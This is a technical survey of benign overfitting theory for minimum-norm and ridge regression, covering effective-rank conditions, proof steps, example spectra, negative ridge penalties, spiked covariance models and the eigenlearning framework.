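The estimate has to hold for all unit vectors at once. Bartlett and colleagues choose at most 9ⁿ points that come within distance 1/4 of every unit vector, and apply the estimate to each. To make it unlikely that the estimate fails at any of these points, t must be of order n, and the deviation grows to order nλₖ₊₁ + √(nΣλᵢ²). The square root is at most √(nλₖ₊₁γ), so the whole deviation is a small fraction of γ if nλₖ₊₁ is a small enough fraction of γ, which is the condition r_k ≥ bn. When it holds, every eigenvalue of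 Aₖ lies within a constant factor of γ, except with probability 2e^(−n/c). The definition of k* depends on the sample size because Aₖ must have roughly the same size in every direction of an n-dimensional space.

Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property of the minimum ℓ_2-norm*, recognised this step as a case of the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem in geometry. By that theorem, random slices through a high-dimensional convex body are nearly round if their dimension is low enough. For the ellipsoid defined by the tail eigenvalues, the highest such dimension is r_k up to constants. Conversely, if the largest eigenvalue of the tail matrix Aₖ is at most L times the smallest, then r_k is at least a constant times n/L. The tail matrix therefore cannot be nearly round when r_k is much smaller than n.

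### The proof: bounds for head and tail

Assume r_k ≥ bn and that k is at most a small fraction of n. For a head direction, dropping the 1 from the denominator of the identity gives the upper bound

zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻²zᵢ / (zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)²

The eigenvalue λᵢ has cancelled, so even a very large variance in one direction adds no extra error. Bᵢ contains the whole tail, so all its eigenvalues are at least about γ and the numerator is at most about n/γ². Bᵢ also contains the other head directions, which can make up to k of its eigenvalues very large, but the remaining n − k are still of order γ. Since zᵢ is independent of Bᵢ, most of the squared length of zᵢ lies in the span of the eigenvectors for those n − k eigenvalues, and zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ is at least about n/γ. The ratio is therefore at most a constant times 1/n, and the whole head contributes at most a constant times k/n.

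The tail needs no leave-one-out step. Every eigenvalue of A is at least about γ, so the tail terms add up to at most a constant times

Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²‖zᵢ‖²/γ² ≈ nΣᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²/γ² = n/R_k

For the lower bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻²zᵢ/(zᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)² is never below 1/‖zᵢ‖², which is about 1/n. Putting the 1 back into the denominator, Bartlett and colleagues find that, for any k up to a small fraction of n, each term is at least a constant times

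(1/n) · (1 + (γ + nλₖ₊₁)/(nλᵢ))⁻²

with high probability. There may be infinitely many terms, so it would be hopeless to require that all of these bounds hold at once. But no term is negative. If each term exceeds its bound with probability at least 1 − δ, then the sum exceeds half the sum of the bounds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

Now suppose r_k < bn, so that γ < bnλₖ₊₁. For each of the first k + 1 directions, the fraction in the lower bound is then at most b + 1, so the term is at least a constant times 1/n. If r_k < bn for every k up to a fixed fraction of n, applying the bound at the largest k in that range shows that the trace is at least a constant, which proves the claim about large k*.

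### Why k* is the right cut

When r_k ≥ bn, the lower bound for direction i is, up to constants, the smaller of 1/n and nλᵢ²/γ². The two are equal at λᵢ = γ/n. We still need to check that, up to constants, λᵢ is at least γ/n for i ≤ k* and at most γ/n for i > k*, where γ is now the sum of the eigenvalues after k*.

Beyond k* every eigenvalue is at most γ/(bn), so nλᵢ²/γ² is the smaller cost. For the directions up to k*, use the fact that k* is the first index to qualify. The cut just before it fails, which means

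(λ_k* + γ)/λ_k* < bn

and hence λ_k* > γ/(bn). All the earlier eigenvalues are at least as large, so up to the constant factor b², 1/n is the smaller cost for them. Adding up the smaller costs gives k*/n + n/R_k*, the same as the upper bound.

The upper and lower bounds also hold for later cuts, as long as r_k ≥ bn and k stays below a small fraction of n. The tail sums at all these cuts agree up to constants, because each is within a constant factor of the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which doesn't depend on the cut. The upper bound from one cut therefore can't fall below the lower bound from another.

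*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler and colleagues, 2021) reaches sufficient conditions by a different route, for Gaussian inputs. It bounds the gap between training and test error only over parameter vectors that interpolate, which avoids the failure of norm-based bounds described earlier. For the Euclidean norm, if the head has far fewer than n directions and the tail's effective rank is far above n, the test error is at most about

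(σ + ‖θ*‖√(γ/n))²

The constant in front of σ² tends to 1, and the tail sum replaces the sum of all eigenvalues. But Lecué and Shang point out that this approach does not give the sharp rate at which the excess risk falls.

### What the theorem establishes

Benign overfitting in this setting requires many more parameters than examples. If only p eigenvalues are positive, R_k can't exceed p − k, so n/R_k* can vanish only if p grows faster than n. With twice as many parameters as examples, interpolation is easy, but the noise part stays above a constant times σ².

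Whether overfitting is benign depends on the variances of the tail directions as well as their number. R_k is the number of tail directions times the ratio of the square of their mean eigenvalue to the mean of their squared eigenvalues. This ratio is 1 only if all the tail eigenvalues are equal. They must therefore be nearly equal when there are not many more than n of them, but can vary more when there are far more.

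The necessity claim applies to minimum-norm linear regression with independent coordinates, not to interpolation in general. For example, the singular kernel smoother described at the start of this report is benign even when inputs have a single coordinate.

### Independence and light tails

Requiring independence excludes most kernels that people use. Bartlett and colleagues name continuous kernels on finite-dimensional inputs as an important case outside their theorem, along with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates very wide neural networks. In an example that Barzilai and Shamir use for an experiment, a single number z is drawn uniformly between 0 and π, and the j-th input coordinate is cos(jz)/j. These coordinates are uncorrelated, but the first determines all the others. For example, it determines the second because cos(2z) = 2cos²(z) − 1. The list zᵢ is then not independent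 of Bᵢ, so the proof fails at the leave-one-out step, though its conclusion may still hold.

Several papers have tried to relax the requirement of light tails. This should work because the main danger for an interpolator is that XXᵀ has very small eigenvalues, which occasional very large inputs need not cause. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) assumes only a "small-ball" property: the projection of the rescaled input onto any k-dimensional subspace lands within κ√k of any given point with probability at most (ℒκ)ᵏ, for a constant ℒ. This property requires neither independent coordinates nor light tails.

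However, Shang's proof does not work for interpolation. It requires a positive lower bound on ‖Xt‖ for every unit vector t in the parameter space, but when there are more parameters than examples, Xt = 0 for some unit vector t. So the theorem's condition on the spectrum can't hold in that case, except in very small dimensions.

Lecué and Shang (2022) study interpolation with heavy-tailed data. They assume independent, symmetric coordinates, but control only about the first log n moments of the inputs and slightly more than four moments of the noise. The excess risk satisfies the same upper bound as for Gaussian data, up to constants, but the guarantee on the probability of failure is weaker.

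*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) reduces the requirement further, to four moments for the noise and slightly more than four for independent input coordinates. For the Euclidean norm, its sufficient conditions match the known necessary ones, so the result does not require light tails. Independence is harder to remove. Another theorem in the paper allows some dependence among the coordinates, provided that convex functions of the inputs stay close to their averages, but it still requires the head to be independent of the tail. The cosine example violates that requirement wherever one separates the head from the tail.

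## Which spectra meet the condition?

Two kinds of spectrum meet the condition. If the covariance stays fixed as n grows, the eigenvalues must fall barely fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the noise part then shrinks extremely slowly. If the dimension grows with n, the leading eigenvalues can fall very fast, as long as far more than n directions share a small common variance.

### A fixed infinite spectrum

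Bartlett and colleagues consider eigenvalues of the form

λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1)

and prove that overfitting is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1.

For α = 1, we can estimate the effective ranks by replacing sums with integrals:

Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ ≈ ∫ₖ^∞ dx/(x ln^β x) = 1/((β − 1) ln^(β−1) k)

Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ² ≈ 1/(k ln^(2β) k)

With λₖ₊₁ ≈ 1/(k ln^β k), the effective ranks are

r_k ≈ k ln k/(β − 1) and R_k ≈ k ln² k/(β − 1)²

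Since r_k grows slightly faster than k, it reaches bn at an index k* of order n/ln n. Both k*/n and n/R_k* are then of order 1/ln n, and so is the noise part. The noise part goes to zero, but squaring the sample size only halves it, because ln(n²) = 2 ln n.

With β = 2 and the spectrum cut where r_k = n, the formula k*/n + n/R_k* gives a rough estimate of the noise part, about 0.38σ² for a thousand examples and 0.18σ² for a million. Reducing it to 0.01σ² would take about 10⁸⁹ examples.

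The condition fails for all other exponents. If α > 1, the eigenvalues decay so fast that r_k is only about k/(α − 1), and k* is therefore a fixed fraction of n. If α < 1, or if α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, so the expected squared length of an input is also infinite.

The window is just as narrow for other fixed spectra. Removing the largest eigenvalue from a tail multiplies the tail sum by 1 − 1/r_k. The tail sums of an infinite spectrum with finite total variance shrink to zero, so the sum of 1/r_k must be infinite. But if r_k increases with k, then k*/n goes to zero only if r_k/k goes to infinity. So r_k must grow slightly faster than k, and it can grow like k ln k but not like k ln² k. For such a spectrum, the noise part therefore can't keep falling as fast as 1/ln^(1+δ) n for any δ > 0, so no choice of eigenvalues does much better than the example.

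The rate improves a lot if the spectrum can change with the sample size. For λ_k = k^(−(1+aₙ)), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign if and only if aₙ goes to zero more slowly than 1/n. They give an excess risk of order aₙ + 1/(naₙ). This is smallest when aₙ is about 1/√n, and the excess risk is then also about 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the eigenvalues would decay roughly as k^(−1.01).

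### Fast decay with a floor

Their second main example has a finite dimension p:

λ_k = e^(−k/τ) + ε for k ≤ p, and zero afterwards

Overfitting could not be benign without the floor ε. If the eigenvalues only fell exponentially, r_k would stay near τ for every k, because a few directions would always dominate the tail. The floor adds a flat tail with a total variance of about εp.

Recall that the tail begins where nλₖ₊₁ drops below the tail sum, up to a constant. Here that means ne^(−k/τ) ≈ εp, so

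k* ≈ τ ln(n/(εp))

The largest eigenvalues in the tail are about εp/n. Together with the floor, they give 1/R_k* ≈ 1/n² + 1/p, up to constants. Overfitting is therefore benign if and only if εp ≪ n ≪ p and ln(n/(εp))/n → 0. The first condition also applies to the equal-variance tails of the previous sections, and the second keeps the head small.

The last condition says that εp/n may go to zero, but not exponentially fast in n. If εp were ne^(−cn), for instance, k* would be about cτn, a fixed fraction of the sample size. When the conditions hold, Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk by a constant times

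(εp + 1)/n + ln(n/(εp))/n + max{1/n, n/p}

The first term comes from the signal and is of order r_0/n, whereas their general theorem gives only √(r_0/n). The ridge approximation supports the smaller value. If the tail sum γ acts as a penalty, a direction with eigenvalue λ and coefficient θ adds an error of λθ²(γ/(nλ + γ))², which is at most θ²γ/(4n). Adamczak and colleagues include the same quantity, the squared length of the signal in the head times γ/n, in their necessary and sufficient conditions for the Euclidean norm.

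Suppose τ = 5, p = 100,000 and ε = 0.00001, so that εp = 1. With n = 1,000, k* is about 35 and the noise part is about 0.05σ², again ignoring constants. The height of the floor has little effect, since making it a billion times lower would raise k* only to about 138 and the noise part to about 0.15σ².

A slowly falling spectrum with finitely many eigenvalues, p, can also meet the condition. If λ_k = k^(−α) with α between 0 and 1, overfitting is benign when p is much larger than n but much smaller than n^(1/(1−α)). For α = 1/2, this upper bound is n².

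### Noise in the inputs

Measurement error can create such a floor. If each of the p input coordinates contains independent noise of variance ε, the covariance changes from Σ to Σ + εI, so every eigenvalue rises by ε. This noise acts as a ridge penalty of about εp, just as the weak tail directions did in the earlier example.

Jones and Whiteley (2025), in *Generalisation and benign over-fitting for linear regression onto random functional covariates*, prove a version of this for inputs that aren't independent of one another. In their model, each example has a hidden location z, such as a point on a map. Its p input coordinates are the values at z of p independent random functions, plus noise of variance σₓ². The label is an unknown function of z plus label noise. The same random functions apply to all examples, so the inputs are dependent. Averaged over the functions and the input noise,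 the inner product of inputs i and j, divided by p, is

K(zᵢ, zⱼ) + σₓ² if i = j, and K(zᵢ, zⱼ) otherwise

for a kernel K that the random functions determine. Ridgeless linear regression on the inputs therefore behaves like kernel ridge regression on the hidden locations, with σₓ² as the penalty.

With fixed σₓ² and a kernel whose eigenvalues fall exponentially, Jones and Whiteley find that the noise part falls at least as fast as (ln n)/n. This agrees with the floor example, since dividing the inputs by √p gives a floor of σₓ²/p, so εp is the constant σₓ² and k* grows like ln n. However, they need p to grow faster than n², not just faster than n. This may be because their assumptions are weaker, since they require only four finite moments of the random functions and the noise.

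They also tried unregularised regression on real data, predicting a city's latitude from its daily temperatures. The data had 2,188 series of 1,450 readings each, from towns and cities on five continents. For each continent, they trained on a random 20% of the cities, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. As they used more readings, the error rose to an initial peak, then fell and levelled off.

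This looks like the predicted pattern, but it's weak evidence of benign overfitting. Latitudes contain almost no measurement error, so the models had little label noise to fit. The training sets had roughly 45 to 180 cities, so even the smallest would need far more than 2,000 readings to satisfy p ≫ n². Jones and Whiteley also didn't measure the spectrum or estimate the lowest achievable error.

### A factor structure in economic data

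Macroeconomic data seem to be good candidates for a spectrum with a few strong directions and a flat tail. Economists often describe a large set of indicators with a factor model, in which a few common factors, such as the business cycle, move many series together and each series also has its own variation. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, work out what this model implies for the spectrum when the number of series p grows much faster than the number of time periods n.

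The factors' eigenvalues grow in proportion to p, while the others stay bounded. As a result, r_0 stays bounded and k* equals the number of factors, so two of the three conditions hold automatically. The third requires a flat tail. With k factors,

n/R_k = nC/(p − k)

where C is 1 for a perfectly flat tail and larger for an uneven one. Correlations between the series that the factors don't explain tend to raise it.

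Carriero and colleagues then measured these quantities in FRED-MD, a standard collection of monthly US indicators, with 122 series over 798 months. The lowest n/R_k they report for any split is about 44, far above zero, reached with 25 factors, where R_k is only 18. They call the evidence "suggestive but inconclusive", but it seems weaker than that. With fewer series than months, a linear model can't interpolate the full data set. Even if the remaining 97 directions had equal variance, n/R_k would be about 8, and the actual tail is uneven enough to make it about five times larger.

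They create the missing directions by adding synthetic copies of the data. Each copy keeps the estimated contribution of the factors and replaces the rest of each series with fresh random noise. As the number of copies grows, the minimum-norm interpolator tends to kernel ridge regression on the factors. The penalty is the tail sum, which here is the sum of the estimated noise variances.

They used the synthetic copies to trace the test error for inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment, training on 399 months and testing on another 399. All four errors rose sharply as the number of parameters neared 399 and fell again beyond it. But only 122 of the predictors were real, so the whole interpolating part of the curve depends on synthetic ones.

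A fuller forecasting test compared the limiting ridge formula with ordinary regression on the same factors. Both models also used the latest value of the target series, and both were refitted on rolling windows of 120 months to forecast every series in the collection. The ridge version had the lower error for 92% of the series one month ahead, and for 99% six and twelve months ahead. The gains were small, averaging about 1% one month ahead, and 34% of the wins at that horizon were statistically significant. With quarterly data, the average gain was about 5% one quarter ahead.

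These forecasts support ridge regression on factors, but they don't test overfitting, because the limiting formula has an explicit penalty and doesn't fit the training labels exactly. Carriero and colleagues conclude that adding parameters helps only because it builds a suitable kernel.

### Which case is typical?

Bartlett and colleagues regard benign overfitting as more generic in a high but finite dimension, where many spectra allow it, than in infinite dimensions, where the eigenvalues must decay at one very specific rate. They suggest that a finite dimension might also be important for deep networks that overfit to predict well, but leave this as an open problem.

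By contrast, Mallinar, Simon and their coauthors treat benign overfitting as the exception and expect many practical interpolating methods to be tempered. This is because they hold the data distribution, including its dimension, fixed as n grows. A kernel on such data typically has an infinite spectrum that doesn't change with n, so it can meet the condition only in the narrow first case.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ over what should change as the sample grows. To show why this matters, the next table keeps the floor example's spectrum fixed, with 100,000 directions, and changes only n.

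| Examples | k* | Noise part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 0.24σ² |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.05σ² |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.10σ² |

More data helps at first because the head takes up a smaller share of the sample, but later it hurts because there are fewer tail directions for each noisy label. As n approaches 100,000, the noise part becomes very large, and beyond 100,000 the model can no longer interpolate. With this data source, overfitting does little harm over a range of sample sizes, but it isn't benign in the limit. Bartlett and colleagues' limit stays within that range by letting p grow faster than n, while a limit with a fixed distribution eventually leaves it. Neither limit shows whether overfitting is harmless for a single data set, so one has to check whether k*/n and n/R_k* are small.

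## How do the signal and regularisation change the result?

The signal part of the excess risk, unlike the noise part, depends on which covariance directions make up the true function. If they lie in the tail of the spectrum, the interpolator fails to recover the function even when the noise part is small. A ridge penalty reduces the noise part but usually increases the signal part, and in some problems the best penalty is negative.

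### Bounds for any penalty

Tsigler and Bartlett bound both parts of the error for ridge regression. Write λ, without a subscript, for the penalty. The predictor is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹**y**

and λ = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator. As before, γ is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. With high probability, the signal part is at most a constant times

Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢθ*ᵢ² + ((λ + γ)/n)² · Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₖ₎ θ*ᵢ²/λᵢ

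and the noise part is at most a constant times

σ² · (k/n + nΣᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²/(λ + γ)²)

With λ = 0, the second expression is the noise part from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

In the signal part, the first sum is the true function's variance in the tail, all of which counts as error. The second sum comes from shrinkage in the head. Ridge regression with penalty λ + γ shrinks the coefficient in a strong direction i by a fraction of about (λ + γ)/(nλᵢ). Squaring this fraction and multiplying by the signal's variance in that direction, λᵢθ*ᵢ², gives the term in the bound. So if two head directions have the same signal variance but one has a tenth of the other's input variance, the model loses about a hundred times as much signal variance in that direction.

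Tsigler and Bartlett also give a form without a sharp cut. With m = (λ + γ)/n, the model keeps a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + m) of each coefficient, and up to constants the two parts are

signal: Σᵢ λᵢθ*ᵢ² · (m/(λᵢ + m))²

noise: (σ²/n) · Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + m))²

The approximate numbers below use this form with the constants set to 1.

The proof doesn't need the independent coordinates that the earlier theorem required. Let H hold the head coordinates of the training inputs, and let Aₖ be the tail matrix WWᵀ plus λI. Then the head parameters satisfy

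θ̂_head + HᵀAₖ⁻¹Hθ̂_head = HᵀAₖ⁻¹**y**

exactly, for any data for which Aₖ is positive definite. If Aₖ were (λ + γ)I, this would be the equation for ridge regression on the head with penalty λ + γ. Tsigler and Bartlett assume that the eigenvalues of Aₖ lie within a constant factor of one another, so the head behaves like that ridge regression up to constants. The rest of the argument needs little more than a good estimate of the covariance of the k head coordinates from n examples, which is easy when k is much smaller than n.

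The bounds assume that the label noise is independent of the inputs. In an example by Shamir where the noise depends on the inputs, the bounds fail even though the eigenvalues of Aₖ are within a constant factor of one another. The lower bounds match the upper ones under extra assumptions. The noise part requires independent coordinates, and the signal part requires averaging over random signs of the true parameters.

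The new signal bound is also much sharper than the old one. With λ = 0 and the cut at k*, it is at most a constant times ‖θ*‖²γ/n. The ridge approximation gave the same order for spectra with a floor.

### Signal in the tail

The earlier example has 100 training points, five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.0001. If the true function depends only on the five strong directions, the model loses about 0.01% of the signal's variance. It loses about 49% if half the signal's variance lies in the weak directions, and about 98% if all of it does. The spectrum and the noise part, 0.06σ², are the same in all three cases.

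Tsigler and Bartlett explain the loss geometrically. When p directions have equal variance, the n training inputs span a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace. This subspace contains only about n/p of the squared length of θ*, and the data carry no information about the rest of θ*. In the tail of the example, n/p is 1%.

The model fits the tail's signal the same way it fits label noise, so both almost vanish from predictions at new inputs. The tail's signal also acts as extra label noise when the model estimates the head, but with a non-negative penalty this harms prediction less than losing the tail's signal does.

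The earlier theorem's guarantee that the signal part vanishes applies only to θ* of bounded length, so these results don't contradict it. In the example, a signal of variance 1 needs parameters with a squared length of 1 if it lies in the head and 10,000 if it lies in the tail.

Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the role of feature weights with 60 noisy observations of cos(3x), where x is uniform between 0 and π and the noise has standard deviation 0.4. With 2,000 equally weighted features, cos(x) through cos(2000x), the interpolator is close to zero away from the training points. Dividing the m-th feature by m moves most of the variance to low frequencies. The interpolator then follows cos(3x), and the high frequencies fit the noise. The same weights would be useless for learning cos(500x).

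Their caption calls the weighted fit "benign overfitting", but with unlimited features it would be tempered. With these weights, the squared length of θ is proportional to the integral of the squared slope of the fitted curve. The shortest solution therefore nearly joins the data points with straight lines, a method whose error from noise tends to (2/3)σ².

### When a penalty helps

Whether to add a penalty depends on the eigenvalues of the tail matrix WWᵀ. Tsigler and Bartlett distinguish three ways to keep the eigenvalues of Aₖ within a constant factor of one another.

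If the tail is too light or has too few directions, some eigenvalues of WWᵀ are close to zero, and the model needs a positive penalty of at least the order of the largest eigenvalue. This happens in the earlier example with 150 tail directions of variance 1/150. A penalty of 9 raises its tail eigenvalues to between 9 and 12.3. The noise part falls from about 1.9σ² to about 0.05σ², and the model loses about 1% of the signal's variance. The "cost of overfitting" defined earlier measures this kind of gap between the ridgeless model and the best ridge model.

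The bounds apply to any spectrum if the penalty λ is large enough, even when the eigenvalues fall so fast that no cut leaves a suitable tail. For a large constant c, it is enough for λ to exceed cn times the eigenvalue at index n/c plus twice the sum of all later eigenvalues. The bounds then reduce to those of classical ridge regression, with λ alone as the penalty.

A small penalty changes little when the tail is already heavy and wide enough. In the example with 10,000 tail directions, the tail sum is 1, so adding a penalty of 1 doubles the total penalty on the head. The noise part only falls from 0.06σ² to 0.05σ², and the signal loss rises from 0.01% to 0.04%. The bounds stay the same, up to constants, for any penalty between zero and the tail sum, and even for moderately negative penalties.

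In the remaining case, the tail is heavy enough to shrink the signal too much, but flat enough that the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are nearly equal. A negative penalty can then cancel most of the shrinkage.

### How a negative penalty works

Ridge regression is usually defined as choosing the θ that minimises ‖Xθ − **y**‖² + λ‖θ‖². When λ is negative and there are more parameters than examples, this expression has no minimum, because θ can grow without limit while every training prediction stays the same. Tsigler and Bartlett therefore define the predictor by the formula for θ̂, which works as long as XXᵀ + λI has only positive eigenvalues.

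This predictor doesn't interpolate. Along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue μ, its training prediction is μ/(μ + λ) times the corresponding part of the labels, so it overshoots the labels when λ is negative. The best predictor in Ranade and Sahai's example overshot in the same way.

Now suppose the tail has a million directions of variance 0.0001, so its variances sum to 100. There are still 100 examples and five signal directions of variance 1.

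| Penalty | Share of each signal coefficient kept | Signal variance lost | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.01σ² |
| −90 | 91% | 1% | 0.05σ² |

The total penalty on the head falls from 100 to 10. If the signal's variance equals σ², this reduction lowers the excess risk from about 0.26σ² to 0.06σ². If the signal's variance is a tenth of σ², the same reduction raises the excess risk from about 0.04σ² to 0.05σ², because the extra noise adds more error than the recovered signal removes.

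The tail has to be flat because the penalty must stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. Here the eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie between about 98 and 102, so subtracting 90 leaves them between about 8 and 12, still close together. With a less even tail, subtracting that much would leave some eigenvalues near or below zero, and the formula would greatly amplify noise or break down.

Tsigler and Bartlett give general conditions under which the best penalty is negative. Let

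S = (γ/n)² · Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₖ₎ θ*ᵢ²/λᵢ

which is the bound on the head's shrinkage error at zero penalty. S must exceed each of the other errors by a large enough constant factor: the noise terms σ²k/n and σ²n/R_k, and the signal variance in the tail. The effective rank r_k must also jump abruptly to a large multiple of n at the cut. Their proof assumes independent coordinates and averages over random signs of the true parameters.

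In this regime, a negative penalty can reduce the excess risk by an arbitrarily large factor. Tsigler and Bartlett don't know whether the conditions are necessary. Kobak and coauthors had earlier proved that a negative penalty can be optimal for a covariance with one strong direction.

However, a negative penalty is a crude correction. In the example, the sample's strong directions have eigenvalues of about 200 in XXᵀ, and its weak directions have about 100. A penalty of −90 multiplies the interpolator's fit by 200/110, or about 1.8, in the strong directions, but by 100/10 = 10 in the weak ones. The tail's noise error therefore grows a hundredfold, which does little harm here only because it starts at 0.0001σ².

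Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, identifies two structural limits of negative ridge, this uneven scaling and the restriction on how negative the penalty can be. Zhao instead runs gradient descent with a negative penalty and stops it early. The coefficients can then be larger than in the ridgeless solution along the strongest directions and smaller along weaker ones. Stopping early also keeps the result finite, even for penalties at which the ridge formula breaks down.

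Sometimes no ridge penalty is ideal, whether positive, zero or negative. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) compares ridge regression with all methods that rescale each principal direction of the sample by a continuous function of its eigenvalue. In a high-dimensional limit, ridge regression can match the best of these methods only if the squared true parameters have the same average size at every non-zero eigenvalue. A signal concentrated in the directions with large eigenvalues violates this condition.

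### A stronger signal direction can raise the error

In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Jiping Li and Rishi Sonthalia find that giving the signal's direction more variance can at first raise the error. They study a covariance with a single "spike", a direction with variance 1 + s, while all other directions have variance 1. They let the dimension d and the sample size n grow together with a fixed ratio q = d/n, then let q go to infinity.

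Suppose θ* has length 1 and points exactly along the spike. For q > 1, their formula for the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk then simplifies to

σ²/(q − 1) + (1 − 1/q) · (1 + s) · (q/(q + s))²

The first term comes from the noise. It vanishes as q grows and doesn't depend on the spike. In the second term, 1 + s is the variance of the signal and q/(q + s) is the fraction of its coefficient that the model loses. This fraction is the shrinkage Tsigler and Bartlett's formula predicts, since the tail sum is about qn and the spike contributes about sn.

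If s stays fixed as q grows, the excess risk tends to 1 + s, so overfitting is tempered. If s grows, but more slowly than q², the excess risk goes to infinity, which Li and Sonthalia classify as catastrophic. Overfitting is tempered again when s is proportional to q², and it is benign only when s grows faster than q².

The next table evaluates the signal part for q = 100.

| s | r_0/n | Signal part | As a share of the signal's variance |
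|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | under 0.001% |

A stronger spike increases both the variance of the labels and the model's ability to learn them. Until s is comparable with q, the model loses most of the coefficient, so the error grows with the signal. The error peaks at about q/4 near s = q, then falls roughly as q²/s.

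"Catastrophic" is therefore misleading for the middle of this range. In every row, the interpolator has a lower excess risk than the 1 + s that would come from always predicting zero. As the spike grows, its error becomes a steadily smaller share of the signal's variance. If θ* shrank enough to keep that variance fixed as s increased, the catastrophic phase would disappear.

This also explains an apparent conflict with the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. Since r_0/n is about q/(1 + s), their condition on the signal holds once s is much larger than q, well before the excess risk in Li and Sonthalia's model goes to zero. But Bartlett and colleagues scale the largest eigenvalue to 1 and consider θ* of bounded length. On that scale, Li and Sonthalia's θ* has length √(1 + s), which grows without limit. Tsigler and Bartlett's bound depends on both the parameters and the eigenvalues. For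 a strong spike, its signal part is of order q²/s, which goes to zero only when s is much larger than q², as Li and Sonthalia find.

The same issue affects their result that aligning the signal with the spike can do harm. For θ* of length 1, they show that turning it towards the spike reduces the excess risk only if s > q(q − 2), which is 9,800 for q = 100. At s = 1,000, a fully aligned signal has an error of 8.2, compared with 0.99 for one at right angles to the spike. But the aligned signal has a variance of 1,001, compared with 1 for the other, so the model learns more than 99% of the aligned signal and almost none of the other. Dividing their formula by the signal's variance shows that alignment always reduces the relative error.

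If θ* is only partly aligned with the spike, even an extremely strong spike can't make overfitting benign. The excess risk then tends to the signal variance outside the spike, which matches Tsigler and Bartlett's tail term.

Li and Sonthalia also consider labels that depend differently on two components of the input. One component lies along the spike and has variance s. The other is spread over all directions, including the spike's, with variance 1 in each. The model receives only their sum. If the labels weight the components by a and b, with a ≠ b, overfitting is never benign under Li and Sonthalia's definition, which subtracts only the label noise from the test error. With s = d and full alignment, the remaining error tends to (a − b)². For Gaussian inputs, no predictor can do better, because the contribution of each component can't be determined from the sum. This case would count as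 benign if the error were measured against the best possible predictor, as Mallinar and colleagues do.

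## Can the test error be computed from the spectrum?

The bounds in the previous sections leave constants unspecified, so they can't predict an actual test error. Several research groups have reached a formula that can, at least approximately. For ridgeless regression it is

test error ≈ E_0 · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²)

Here vᵢ is the true function's coefficient in direction i. For a kernel with eigenfunctions φᵢ, the true function is Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x), and in linear regression vᵢ = √λᵢ·θ*ᵢ, so vᵢ² is the signal's variance in that direction. The other quantities depend only on the eigenvalues and the sample size n:

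- κ, the effective regularisation, is the positive solution of Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.
- Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), the learnability of direction i, is the fraction of vᵢ that the model recovers on average.
- E_0 = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²), the overfitting coefficient, is the factor by which the model multiplies label noise in its test error.

A direction whose eigenvalue equals κ has learnability 1/2. Learnability is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above κ and about λᵢ/κ for those far below. Tsigler and Bartlett's approximate bounds use γ/n, the tail sum divided by the sample size, in place of κ. In the running example of five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, γ/n is 0.01 and κ is 0.0104.

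### A fixed budget of learning

The learnabilities add up to n by the definition of κ. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) describes this sum as a budget in which each training example supplies one unit of learnability and the spectrum determines how the total is divided among the directions. The next table shows the shares for the three familiar spectra, again with n = 100.

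| Input variances | κ | Lᵢ, signal directions | Lᵢ, other directions | E_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1 and 10,000 of 0.0001 | 0.0104 | 0.99 | 0.0095 | 1.06 |
| 5 of 1 and 150 of 1/150 | 0.0039 | 0.996 | 0.63 | 2.87 |
| 10,005, all equal to 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

In the first two rows, the five signal directions account for about 5 units and the tail directions for the other 95. The squares of the tail directions' shares sum to 0.9 when the 95 units are split among 10,000 directions and to 60 when they are split among 150, which nearly triples E_0. E_0 would be infinite if n directions each accounted for a full unit.

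The learnability of a function f with E[f²] = 1 is E[f·f̂], where f̂ is the function fitted to noiseless values of f. Simon and colleagues proved that for ridgeless regression, the learnabilities over any complete orthonormal set of functions add up to exactly n for every training set with an invertible kernel matrix. This requires no assumption about the inputs. With a positive ridge penalty, the sum is less than n. A kernel that learns some functions well must therefore learn others poorly.

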